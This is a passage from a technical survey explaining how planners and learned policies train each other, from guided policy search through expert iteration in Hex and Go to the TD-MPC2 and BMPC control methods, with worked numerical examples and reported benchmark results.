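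Memory can make up for some missing inputs, and the planner can help choose what to store. *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States* (Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that can write numbers at one step and read them at the next. The planner treats these numbers as part of the state. During training, it optimizes them to make the right action easier for the network later on, for example by storing the location of a hole before the robot inserts a peg. The network then only has to reproduce the values.

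### Limiting each step

The planner and network agree exactly only once the algorithm has converged, and five iterations may not be enough. Montgomery and Levine (2016), in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*, therefore asked what each iteration achieves. Mirror descent is a general optimization method that alternates between two steps. It first minimizes the cost within a set distance of the current solution, measured by a divergence such as KL, and then projects the result onto the nearest solution that satisfies the constraints.

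In each iteration of guided policy search, the planner first minimizes cost while keeping its KL divergence from the network below a limit. Supervised learning then finds the network closest to the planner's new behavior. This version needs no multipliers. If the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the supervised problem is convex, the method is exactly mirror descent, and the network's cost never rises from one iteration to the next. With neural networks and nonlinear dynamics, the supervised step is only an approximate projection.

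For that case, Montgomery and Levine bound how much worse than the planner the network can be. If d_t is the largest KL divergence between the two in any state at step t, then step t adds at most

√(2d_t) × (largest cost of one step + 2 × largest total cost from step t to the end).

The bound is very loose. For a 150-step task with a cost of at most 1 per step, a divergence of only 0.0001 nats per step allows an extra cost of 322, more than twice the worst possible total of 150. Montgomery and Levine found that minimizing the bound directly makes learning very slow, and they used it instead to get a simpler rule for setting the limit. For example, if the planner's improvement should have lowered the network's cost from 100 to 80 but the cost fell only to 90, the limit stays the same. If the cost fell only to 95, the limit shrinks by a third, so the planner takes smaller steps when the network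 falls too far short of the expected improvement.

Montgomery and Levine tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to put a peg into a hole. In the hardest version, the planner knew where the hole was and the network did not, so the network had to find it by moving the peg around. This search was carried out with the arm, so it isn't evidence of internal search. After twelve iterations, the best mirror-descent variant succeeded in 91.67% of cases and the older method with multipliers in 75%. With four hole positions and three training runs, those figures probably mean 11 and 9 successes out of 12, so the advantage is suggestive at best. They argue that no network could learn this task from a planner that didn't adapt, since such a planner would go straight to the hole, but they didn't test one.

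### What later methods kept

The multipliers and the linear-quadratic planner turned out to be replaceable. Later methods kept the penalty for departing from what the network would do, and many kept the *privileged* teacher, which has information during training that the network won't have when deployed.

Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, separated the planner's two jobs of flying the drone and supplying the labels. The methods differ in how they assign them:

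| Method | Controls the drone in training | Supplies the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Planner | Planner |
| DAgger | Network, sometimes the planner | Planner |
| MPC-guided policy search | Planner with penalty | Planner with penalty |
| PLATO | Planner with penalty | Planner without penalty |

In PLATO, the penalty brings the drone into states that the network would reach, as DAgger does, but without giving the network control. The penalty applies only to the current step, for which sensor readings are already available. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to fit an approximation of the network or return the drone to the same starting positions. In simulated flights with lasers and cameras, Kahn and colleagues report far fewer crashes than with DAgger or MPC-guided policy search, and often a better final policy.

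PLATO's labels, however, are the planner's own best actions, chosen without regard to what the network can't observe. Training gives more weight to labels where a deviation would do more harm, which would be enough to reach −0.6 in the example with situations A and B. But the weighting can't make the planner switch to a route that the network could follow.

*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing et al., 2024) shows why that matters, using a teacher that is itself a network trained by reinforcement learning. In one task, the teacher can tell safe cells from lava in a maze, but the student can't. An ordinary teacher takes the short way through, and students that imitate it fail. Messikommer and colleagues subtract the KL divergence between teacher and student from the teacher's reward, and also train the teacher directly to reduce that divergence. Their teacher goes around the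 maze, and the student follows it to the goal in every test.

They also trained a simulated quadrotor to avoid obstacles, with a teacher that knew the distance to each obstacle and a student that had a forward-facing camera. Every teacher succeeded more than 98% of the time. Students succeeded 8% of the time with DAgger, 38% with the new architecture but no adaptation by the teacher, and 46% with adaptation. The adapted teacher had learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, which kept the obstacles in view. The 8-point gain from adaptation is uncertain, because each method had only three training runs and the success rate without adaptation had a standard deviation of 11 points. Even with adaptation, the student fails more than half the time, so most of the gap between student and teacher remains.

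Legged robots also learn from privileged teachers, but not always by imitation. Messikommer and colleagues cite SoloParkour, a 2024 system for locomotion from camera images, in which the student uses reinforcement learning on experience the teacher collected. The student can then learn behavior that suits its own sensors without changes to the teacher.

The planner can also remain in use after training. *Guided Policy Search using Sequential Convex Programming for Initialization of Trajectory Optimization* (Kim, Elango and colleagues, 2021) considers landing a reusable rocket, where the controller must respect hard limits on thrust and tilt. The planner solves a sequence of convex approximations to the landing problem, with a penalty for departing from the network's actions. Once trained, the network proposes a complete trajectory, and the planner starts from that proposal instead of a straight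 line. In simulation, this made the planner converge quickly and reliably. The network's errors matter less here than in the quadrotor, because the planner corrects the proposal before the rocket follows it.

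## Tree search and network in Hex and Go: expert iteration

The rocket planner converges faster when it starts from the network's proposal, but the network does not train further on the resulting plans. In expert iteration, those better plans become the next training labels, so a stronger network makes a stronger planner, which trains a stronger network. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed the method for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind developed it independently in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself.

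Board games remove two of the difficulties that the quadrotor network had. The rules give the planner an exact model, and the network receives the same board as the planner. Any gap between the network and the planner must therefore have other causes.

### The training loop

The planner is the *expert* and the network is the *apprentice*. One round goes like this:

1. The current apprentice plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from them.
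2. The expert runs a tree search from each position and records which moves the search favored.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those records by supervised learning.
4. The program rebuilds the expert around the new apprentice, whose predictions direct the next searches toward promising moves.

DAgger shares steps 1 to 3, since it has an expert label states that the learner reaches. In the online version of expert iteration, each apprentice also trains on the labels from all earlier rounds, and Anthony and colleagues point out that removing step 4 from this version leaves DAgger. With a fixed expert, the apprentice can normally play at best about as well as the expert. Rebuilding the expert raises that limit in every round.

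The speed of learning depends on how much stronger the rebuilt expert is than its apprentice, and on how much of that difference the next apprentice learns. A longer search makes the expert stronger, but each label then takes longer to produce, and labeling already takes up most of the running time. Very short searches produce labels quickly, but according to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), if a short search mostly agrees with the network, the program can collect plenty of labels and learn little from them.

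### Imitating a plain search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. Black wins by connecting the top edge to the bottom with an unbroken chain of stones, and White by connecting the left edge to the right. Anthony and his coauthors used a nine-by-nine board.

Their first expert was a tree search with no network in it. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down through the positions already in the tree. When it reaches a new position, it adds that position to the tree, plays random moves to the end of the game and records who won. Inside the tree, a simplified version of the rule is to take the move with the highest value of

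wins/visits + c × √(ln(total visits)/visits).

The last term favors moves with few visits, and c (0.25 here) sets how strongly. Suppose that after 100 simulations from a position, move A has won 36 of its 60 and move B has won 4 of its 8. A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.69, so the search tries B next even though A has the higher win rate. After 10,000 simulations, the search plays the move it has visited most.

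The apprentice could learn from this search in two ways. A *chosen-move target* gives probability 1 to the move that the search played. A *visit-count target* gives each move its share of the 10,000 visits. The difference matters when moves are close. If the search visited two moves 5,100 and 4,900 times, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the loss with the chosen-move target is −ln(0.3), or 1.20, the same as if the second move were a blunder. With the visit-count target, the loss is only 0.10 above its minimum. It would be 1.14 above its minimum if the visits were 9,900 and 100. Training on visit counts therefore penalizes the network's errors more when the choice between moves matters more.

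Anthony and his coauthors trained one network on each kind of target, using 100,000 positions. The two networks' error rates in predicting the search's move differed by less than one percentage point, but the network trained on visit counts was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo. A 50-point Elo lead means winning about 57% of games, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75%. How often a network matches its planner's move is therefore an incomplete measure of how much it has learned, because some mismatches barely weaken its play.

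Three further batches of 100,000 positions, collected as in DAgger, added another 120 Elo. The resulting network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, which is too few games to distinguish the result from an even match. A single pass through the network was now about as good as 10,000 simulations. The gap between planner and policy had closed, but the planner was fairly weak and judged new positions by random play.

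### Rebuilding the search around the network

The next step was to put the network inside the search. The program adds a bonus to each move's score,

100 × (network's probability for the move)/(visits + 1).

A move with a network rating of 0.3 gets a bonus of 30 before its first visit, 0.3 after 99 visits and 0.03 after 999. The network therefore determines which moves the search tries first, and the simulation results gradually outweigh its ratings.

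The network-guided search won 97% of its games against the plain search. Evaluating the network halved the search's speed, but this mattered much less than the guidance, since doubling the number of simulations in the plain search wins only 56% of games against the original. In Elo terms, the network added about 600 points and a doubling adds about 40. The network and the plain search had been equally strong, so the large gain probably came from their different weaknesses. The network had generalized from hundreds of thousands of other positions, while the search could check what follows from the current position.

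Anthony and colleagues then ran the full loop from this starting point and compared it with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no planner and raises the probability of moves from games the network won. Expert iteration learned faster and reached a higher level. Later apprentices, acting without search, comfortably beat the experts that had produced the early training labels, even though each apprentice learned by imitation.

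They later added a *value network*, which estimates the probability of winning from a position, so that the search relied less on random play. Generating games between experts to train it would have taken too much computation, so they used games between apprentices. The final search won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move.

### What the visit counts optimize

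Since the apprentice learns to reproduce visit counts, it matters what those counts represent. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero use a slightly different rule from the one above. At each position in the tree, the search takes the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N/(1 + n).

Q is the move's average value in the simulations so far, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, so the moves' scores tend to even out.

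Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, use this to give a short derivation of the result in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. Write y for a move's share of the visits, n/N, and ignore the 1 in the denominator. The score becomes Q + λP/y, where λ = c/√N. If all the scores equal the same number α, then

y = λP/(α − Q),

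with α set so that the shares add up to one. These are also the shares that maximize

Σ yQ − λ KL(network‖search),

because the derivative of this expression with respect to any move's share is that move's score, and at the maximum all those derivatives must be equal. Since the search tends to even out the scores, its visit counts come close to this maximum.

Suppose two actions have values 1 and 0, the network gives each a probability of 0.5, and λ is 0.5. Their shares are then 0.25/(α − 1) and 0.25/α. These add up to one when α is 1.309, which gives the better action 0.81 and the worse one 0.19.

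If the network is then trained on that result and fits it perfectly, the second search starts with probabilities of 0.81 and 0.19. With the same values and the same λ, α is 1.433 and the probability of the better action rises to 0.93. The table shows three rounds of this process. Divergences are in nats, with the search as the second argument, as in the formula.

| Round | Better action, before search | Better action, after search | Gain in value | Divergence from current network | Divergence from original network |
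|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.21 |

In each round, the network learns to imitate the search results, and the next search starts from the updated network. By the third round, the search changes the network's choices very little, even though the program's behavior is further from its starting point than in any earlier round. Most of the optimization happened in the earlier searches, and its results are now stored in the network's weights.

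Repetition can also greatly reduce the number of simulations needed. If c is 2, then λ = 0.5 corresponds to 16 simulations. A single search starting from equal probabilities would need about 1,900 simulations to give the better action a probability of 0.98, while the three short searches use 48 altogether. The program also has to train the network twice between searches, which is worthwhile only if what the network learns applies to many positions.

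The example assumes that the values are correct. If the search reversed them, three rounds would instead give the worse action a probability of 0.98. AlphaGo Zero has some protection against this. Its value estimates are trained on who won each game, and random noise added to the network's probabilities at the start of each search gives unlikely moves a chance of being explored. A new network also has to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it generates any training data.

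The order of the KL divergence also affects the result. Reversing it would give shares proportional to P × exp(Q/λ), the kind of exponential weighting that MPPI uses, and the better action would rise to 0.88 in the first round instead of 0.81. The order that describes AlphaZero's search heavily penalizes giving almost no visits to a move that the network considers plausible. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines, one paying out 60% of the time and the other 40%. The search never stops trying the worse machine, although its share of visits falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Visit counts are therefore more spread out than optimal play would be.

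Visit counts are also crude with few simulations. With five simulations and up to 18 actions, most actions get no visits, and a good move found on the last simulation gets only one. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* therefore tests replacing the counts with the exact solution of the formula. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, this clearly improved on MuZero with five simulations per move but made only a small difference with 50. At five simulations, most of the improvement came from using the exact solution as the network's training target. The search had evidently gathered more information than its visit counts contained.

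Frankston and Howard apply the formula at every position in the tree, working back from the ends of the branches. Their search assigns simulations according to the network's probabilities, which makes it less adaptive but lets the program evaluate many positions at once. In Connect Four, Othello and Dots and Boxes, networks trained this way matched ordinary AlphaZero networks in about a third of the training time.

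### The gap in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. A single network outputs both move probabilities and a value, and the search uses the value instead of playing simulated games to the end. Silver and colleagues describe each round as finding a stronger policy by search and then projecting it back onto the policies the network can represent. The larger of two versions trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play.

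They then ran a tournament that included the raw network, which played its most probable move. The programs with search had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

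Without any search, the network was almost as strong as the complete program that had beaten a professional two years earlier. With search, it gained 2,130 points. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though ratings so far apart depend on a chain of results against players in between. The gap slightly overstates how much the network failed to learn, because the tournament search ran more than twelve times as long as the 0.4-second searches the network was trained to imitate.

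More detailed figures exist for KataGo, an open-source Go program that also trains on its own searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rates one of its networks without search at about 2,738 on a scale used for human professionals, the level of a weak professional. Eight simulations per move add 325 points. With 512 simulations the rating is 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. The figures in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) imply about 5,124 for the same network with 4,096 simulations. Between 8 and 4,096 simulations, each doubling therefore adds more than 200 points. These ratings assume that an advantage in games between KataGo networks carries over to games against people, so the highest ones are rough.

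Weaker and stronger KataGo networks gained similar amounts from additional search. This is some evidence that improving the network does not reduce the benefit of search, at least in Go and at the strengths reached so far.

### Why the gap persists

In the two-action example, the gain from search shrinks by more than half each round. If a network learned perfectly from accurate searches, search would eventually stop improving on it. Hex and Go networks have not reached that point.

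One reason for the gap is that the search keeps improving during training. The Hex apprentice had caught up with the plain search, but the gap reopened once the search used the apprentice's predictions. AlphaGo Zero's network trained on the most recent 500,000 games, so many of its labels came from searches guided by older networks. This part of the gap should disappear when the search stops finding better moves.

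*Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) measured the gap in Hex at different stages of training by playing each raw network against the same network with a tree search of 800 simulations per move. These games were part of a larger tournament.

| Network | Lead of tree search over raw network, Elo |
|---|---|
| 9×9 board, training epoch 10 of 450 | 481 |
| 9×9 board, epoch 230 | 244 |
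| 9×9 board, epoch 450 | 171 |
| 9×9 board, trained as in AlphaZero | 123 |
| 13×13 board, trained as in AlphaZero | 269 |

On the small board the gap narrows as training goes on, as one would expect if the search is running out of improvements to teach the network. Even at the smallest gap, the search wins about two games in three. These figures understate the gap in normal play, because the tournament used every legal opening move and some of those nearly decide the game. The difference between Hex and KataGo is also unsurprising, because nine-by-nine Hex is so small that its winning strategy has been computed, and a strong player soon has little left to gain from searching. The gap on the larger board is more than twice as wide.

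Limited capacity can permanently prevent the network from matching the search. Suppose two positions look the same to the network, but the action that is better in one is worse in the other. The search handles them separately and raises the probability of the better action from 0.50 to 0.81 in each. The network learns the average, which is 0.50, so every later search starts from there and gains the same 0.31. Guided policy search would have made the planner settle on the same action in both positions. In expert iteration, the search can keep choosing a different action in each, so the gap between search and network remains and the complete program plays better.

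Some of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from a network that could learn more from the same data. Silver and colleagues trained several architectures on the same self-play games. Replacing an ordinary convolutional network with a residual one, whose shortcut connections make deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo when they combined each network with search. The labels were identical, so the older design had failed to learn something they contained.

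*Policy Gradient Search* plans without a search tree. It makes a temporary copy of the network and trains the copy by reinforcement learning on simulated continuations of the current game, changing only the part that outputs move probabilities to save time. Across six networks, this was about 65 Elo stronger than simulations with an unchanged copy, and only about 20 Elo weaker than tree search. A network of the same size therefore guides the simulations better when it can specialize in the current game, which suggests that some of the gap comes from making one set of weights serve every position.

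Other positions need a specific calculation. A *ladder* in Go is a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group and the other repeatedly extends it, sometimes across the whole board. A single distant stone can decide whether the group is captured. Human beginners learn ladders early, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A search can play out the chase move by move, whereas the raw network applies the same fixed number of layers to a ladder as to an obvious reply.

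If such positions matter, the network should agree with search most of the time but occasionally be far off. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) found a similar pattern when it measured the KL divergence between KataGo's raw policy and the result of a 100,000-visit search in a small number of games. A later, stronger network had a smaller average divergence than an earlier one, but its largest divergences were more extreme.

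Chess shows the effect of depth more directly. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) tested a network trained on the visit counts of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. Without search, the network solved 99.9% of puzzles with a forced mate in one move, 92.6% with a mate in three and 58.0% with a mate in five. Longer puzzles require more correct moves in a row, which explains part of the drop. But if the later positions in each puzzle are about as hard as the shorter puzzles, the network finds the first move in roughly 94% of mates in three and only 75% of mates in five. So the first move itself seems to get harder to find as the mate gets deeper.

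Miłosz and colleagues suggest that the gap also arises because visit counts are a poor target for a network that will play without search. The counts leave some probability on inferior moves, and the training games come from players that used search, so a weaker player without search reaches different positions. They continued training the network on games it played against itself without search, rewarding wins instead of imitation. Accuracy on a large set of puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. The best variant gained about 17 ± 8 Elo, though choosing the best of many variants probably inflates that figure. The extra training lasted only 2,000 steps, but if the wrong target were the main cause of the gap, correcting it would probably have helped more.

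None of these measurements shows how the network stores what it learns from search. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, studied this by adding tactical knowledge to the search and later removing it. They trained small AlphaZero-style networks on Go and on Gomoku, a game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. In some training runs, a hand-written module directed the search toward urgent moves, such as blocking a line that was about to win. The network never received the module's output as an input, so it could learn the behavior only from the positions and visit counts that the guided searches produced.

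When tested with the module off and a search of 32 simulations, networks trained without the module made the necessary defensive move in 13.8% of Gomoku positions and 0.6% of Go positions. Networks trained with it did so in 26.3% and 33.8%. Switching the module back on raised the figure to nearly 100% in both games, as its design guarantees. So the networks had learned part of the behavior but still depended on the module for most of it.

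In Gomoku, much of even that partial improvement came from the remaining search. The raw network's probability for tactical moves rose only from 2.5% to 3.4%, while the share of search visits going to those moves rose from 5% to 10%. In Go, the raw network's probability rose much more, from 0.3% to 24%.

Li and colleagues also tested defensive patterns that were absent from the networks' training. On new examples of familiar patterns, networks trained with the module did 17.3 percentage points better than those trained without it, but on unfamiliar patterns the advantage was 1.3 points. A network that had learned to check whether the opponent was about to win should have done better on unfamiliar patterns, so these networks had probably learned responses to particular arrangements of stones. The networks were trained for only 40 rounds, however, and one trained as long as AlphaGo Zero's might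 generalize further.

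## A sampling planner beside its policy: TD-MPC2 and BMPC

Hex and Go have known rules and a limited list of legal moves. A simulated humanoid can have 21 controls, each taking any value within a range, and a program that starts without a model of the body has to learn one. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) combines a learned model with MPPI and trains a policy network to propose some of the samples. The policy can also do the task without the planner, so researchers can measure what the planner adds by switching it off.

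### The parts of TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 learns five components from experience:

- The *encoder* turns an observation into a list of 512 numbers, called the latent state.
- The *dynamics network* predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action.
- The *reward network* predicts the reward for that action.
- The *value function*, written Q, estimates the total future reward from taking an action and then following the policy. It counts later rewards for less.
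- The *policy* proposes actions.

The model only has to predict later latent states, rewards and values, not reconstruct observations. Hansen and his coauthors used the same settings on 104 simulated tasks.

At each decision, the planner goes through these steps:

1. Run the policy forward in the model to get 24 sequences of three actions.
2. Draw another 488 sequences from a bell curve centered on the previous plan, shifted by one step.
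3. Score all 512 sequences with the model.
4. Keep the best 64, weight them exponentially by score as in MPPI, and fit a new bell curve to them.
5. Sample from the new curve and repeat, for six rounds in all (eight for bodies with 20 or more controls). Then draw an action for the first step from the final curve and execute it.

Six rounds require 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 evaluations of the model, as Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, point out.

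The policy supplies less than 5% of the samples, and the planner can depart from them without penalty. If the policy instead served as the prior in MPPI, as Honda suggests, it would affect the final choice as well as the candidates.

TD-MPC2's policy learns to choose actions with high Q-values, with an entropy bonus that rewards randomness, so it too is not distilled from the planner.

### What the value function stores

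The score of a three-step plan is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q,

where the r's are predicted rewards, Q is the estimated value at the end of the plan and γ is the discount factor. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies and tasks, γ is 0.99. If every step earned a reward of 1, the total would be 100. The three simulated steps would contribute 2.97 of that and the value function 97.03.

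Suppose a humanoid can lunge forward, earning 0.9 per step and ending off balance in a state worth 20. It can also take a steadier stride, earning 0.6 per step and ending upright in a state worth 60. The lunge has the higher total simulated reward, 2.67 compared with 1.78. Once the planner adds the discounted value of each ending state, the stride scores higher, 60.0 compared with 22.1. The planner avoids the fall without simulating it because the value function assigns the off-balance state a low value.

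The value function's training target for each recorded step is the reward received plus γ times its own estimate for the next state, assuming the policy acts there. Each update carries information about rewards one step backward, so after many updates the estimates reflect rewards hundreds of steps away. Meanwhile, the policy shifts toward actions with higher estimated values, and the value function then learns to evaluate the improved policy. Most of the long-range optimization happens in this loop during training, and its results are stored in the weights. The value function is the largest part of the system, with 3.2 million of the 5.4 million parameters.

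This limits how well the planner can adapt to a new objective. If somebody replaced the reward network but kept the old value function, only the three simulated rewards would change. The planner would still compare hundreds of plans at every decision, but it would often choose plans that lead to states that were valuable under the old objective.

### Measuring what the planner adds

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's planner with its raw policy throughout training. The policy nearly matched the planner on Walker Run, a fairly simple two-legged task, but fell far behind on Humanoid Run and Dog Run. Spieler and Behnke later measured final scores, out of 1,000, of 344 for the planner and 65 for the policy on Humanoid Run, and 358 and 89 on Dog Run.

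To see what the planner was doing, Wang and his coauthors defined the quantity

ΔQ = score of the planner's chosen sequence − average score of the policy's proposals,

with both scores calculated by the formula above. If the policy's proposals average 44 and the planner's final sequence scores 59, then ΔQ is 15. On Walker Run there was little left for the planner to improve. On the two harder tasks, ΔQ kept rising during training. In nine-by-nine Hex the gap between search and network narrowed with training, but here the planner's contribution grew because the policy was failing to keep up.

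ΔQ directly measures the gain in value at a single decision, and it takes little extra computation because the planner has already scored all the sequences. It differs from the planner-policy gap in episode scores. The value at the end of each sequence is calculated as if the policy takes over after three steps, but the planner actually keeps replanning, so its total advantage may be much larger than ΔQ. The policy's proposals are also random draws, so some of ΔQ may only reflect the randomness that the policy keeps for exploration.

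A bigger problem is that both scores are the model's estimates. A planner that selects sequences by estimated value tends to select overestimated ones. If 512 sequences were all equally good and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest-scoring one would score about 30 points above average. MPPI's averaging removes some of this overestimation, but not errors that similar sequences share.

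*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang et al., 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the rewards its policy collected over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a hopping robot that only had to stand, 231% too high for a trotting dog and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with hands. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the error would cancel out of ΔQ, but if every estimate were too high by the same percentage, ΔQ would be inflated by that percentage too. Episode scores confirm that the planner adds much more on the harder tasks, but the size of ΔQ on those tasks is not reliable.

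### Why the value errors persist

In ordinary reinforcement learning, overestimates tend to be corrected because the policy tries the overrated actions, and the estimates fall when the reward is lower than predicted. In TD-MPC2, the planner collects the data, but the value function estimates the return from following the policy. When the planner and the policy choose different actions, the data contains few examples of the policy's actions, so errors in their estimated values can persist for a long time.

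Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that looks one step ahead. From one starting point it always finds the best reward, so it never visits another end state whose value it overestimates. When it later starts somewhere else, the overestimate leads it to the wrong place. An agent without look-ahead would have gone to the overestimated state immediately and corrected the error.

They also prove that planning multiplies the effect of value errors by at most γ^(H−1), where H is the horizon, and suggest that this explains TD-MPC2's good results despite its overestimates. But with γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the guaranteed reduction is only about 2%. The planner's success probably depends more on the value function ranking nearby states correctly, which it can do even when all its estimates are too high.

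Their remedy is to also reward the policy for choosing actions that the planner was likely to choose in the same state, while still rewarding it for high-value actions. This takes fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced the overestimates and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a humanoid with 61 controls. Imitation alone worked nearly as well on the two tasks where they tried it. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) describes these methods using a single weight, λ, on staying close to the planner. TD-MPC2 has λ = 0, and pure imitation is the limit as λ goes to infinity.

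### Distilling the planner: BMPC

In bootstrapped model predictive control (BMPC), Wang and his coauthors keep TD-MPC2's model and planner but train the policy purely to imitate the planner's output. The improved policy then gives the planner better samples, so BMPC is expert iteration with MPPI as the expert.

The planner's final bell curve has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each control. The policy outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s. For one control, the training loss is

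KL(planner‖policy) = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (m − μ)²)/(2s²) − ½,

plus a small bonus for randomness. Say the planner's curve has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy's has 0.2 and 0.3. The loss is 1.15 nats. Correcting only the mean reduces it to 0.65, and the rest disappears when the standard deviation also matches. If the policy instead kept its wrong mean but narrowed its standard deviation to 0.1, the loss would rise to 4.5. The policy therefore learns how precise each action has to be, much as the Hex network learned from visit counts how much the choice between moves mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained on the executed actions instead, the policy's standard deviation tended to come out too large.

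BMPC also changes the value function's training target. For each recorded state, it uses the model to predict one step of the current policy, then sets the target to the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The value function therefore always evaluates the latest policy, even when the recorded action came from an old planner. Predicting more steps would introduce more model error.

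Imitation also needs up-to-date labels. BMPC stores the planner's curve for every state it visits, but these labels go out of date as the model, the value function and the policy improve. Earlier expert-iteration systems recomputed 99% or more of the labels in each training batch and then discarded them. With BMPC's planner, doing this for a batch of 256 states would take more than two million model evaluations per update. BMPC instead uses *lazy reanalysis*, which replans 20 samples at every tenth update and stores the new labels for reuse. It replans 20 of every 2,560 samples, or 0.8%, and adds 10–20% to the training time. Replanning less often noticeably hurt performance, and replanning more often did not significantly improve it.

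Wang and colleagues tested BMPC on 42 tasks, 28 from the Control Suite and 14 from HumanoidBench. It matched or beat TD-MPC2 on most of them. On the seven hardest Control Suite tasks, all with dog or humanoid bodies, BMPC needed on average a quarter as many steps as TD-MPC2 to reach a score of 795.

The BMPC paper then tested where the improvement came from. Giving TD-MPC2 an additional policy trained by imitation didn't improve performance when that policy was used only to propose samples, whether alone or alongside the original policy. Performance did improve when the imitating policy replaced the original completely, so that the value function learned to evaluate it. Six rounds of sampling can evidently make up for mediocre proposals, but they can't correct the value function's estimates for states beyond the third step. The planner's improvements therefore help most when the policy learns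 to imitate them and the value function learns to evaluate that policy.

### How far the gap closes

On the Control Suite, Wang and colleagues found that BMPC's raw policy performed nearly as well as its planner, and they suggest using the policy alone where decisions have to be fast. Spieler and Behnke ran TD-MPC2 and BMPC with and without planning on a wider mix of tasks. The last row averages seven of their eight HumanoidBench tasks, leaving out a reaching task with much larger scores.

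| Task | TD-MPC2 planner | TD-MPC2 policy | BMPC planner | BMPC policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 595 | 551 | 587 | 564 |
| Humanoid Run | 344 | 65 | 528 | 458 |
| Dog Run | 358 | 89 | 678 | 670 |
| Dog Walk | 933 | 298 | 937 | 930 |
| Control Suite, average of 8 | 657 | 367 | 711 | 706 |
| HumanoidBench Maze | 169 | 111 | 349 | 121 |
| HumanoidBench Slide | 237 | 14 | 442 | 250 |
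| HumanoidBench, average of 7 | 150 | 34 | 289 | 187 |

In the Control Suite, distillation raises the policy's performance almost to the planner's, even as the planner improves. In guided policy search, the gap closed partly because the planner lost some performance. BMPC's policy on Dog Run is almost twice as good as TD-MPC2's planner.

On HumanoidBench the policy rises from 23% of its planner's score to 65%. One likely reason for the large remaining gap is that the planner was still improving. Its scores were far below the benchmark's targets, which are mostly 700 or 800, so the labels were probably still changing. The policy may also need more capacity or more data for a body with 61 controls. The scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

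On eight tasks with a robot arm, BMPC's policy had a success rate of 83%, compared with 58% for its planner. With three trained agents per task, these rates seem to correspond to 20 and 14 successful agents out of 24, so chance may explain much of the difference. But errors in the model or value function can also make the planner replace a good proposal with a worse one.

BMPC's policy probably doesn't repeat the planner's computation. The policy has only three layers after the encoder, while simulating even one plan requires running the three-layer dynamics network three times in a row. The policy could still compare a few actions with less computation, but learned responses seem enough to explain why it nearly matches the planner on the Control Suite.

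Pure imitation doesn't seem to be the best way to train the policy, however. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) ran BMPC and several newer methods for three million steps on 13 HumanoidBench tasks. BMPC averaged 527, Lin and colleagues' mixture of imitation and value maximization averaged 674, and PL-MPC, the paper's own method, averaged 702. PL-MPC gives more weight to actions from successful episodes. It also lowers a plan's score when the members of its value ensemble disagree about the final state, which makes it less likely to choose plans that look good only because of an error. Removing that penalty reduced the score on a hurdles task from 466 to 296, though results varied widely between training runs.

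### Keeping some sampling at run time

A good policy can also make the remaining search much smaller. Spieler and Behnke's method, Dream-MPC, takes five proposals from the policy, improves each with one gradient step through the model, and executes the first action of the best one. This needs 15 model evaluations instead of the full planner's 9,216. With BMPC's networks it averages 725 on the Control Suite, slightly more than the full planner's 711. On the seven HumanoidBench tasks it averages 377, compared with 289 for the full planner and 187 for the policy alone.

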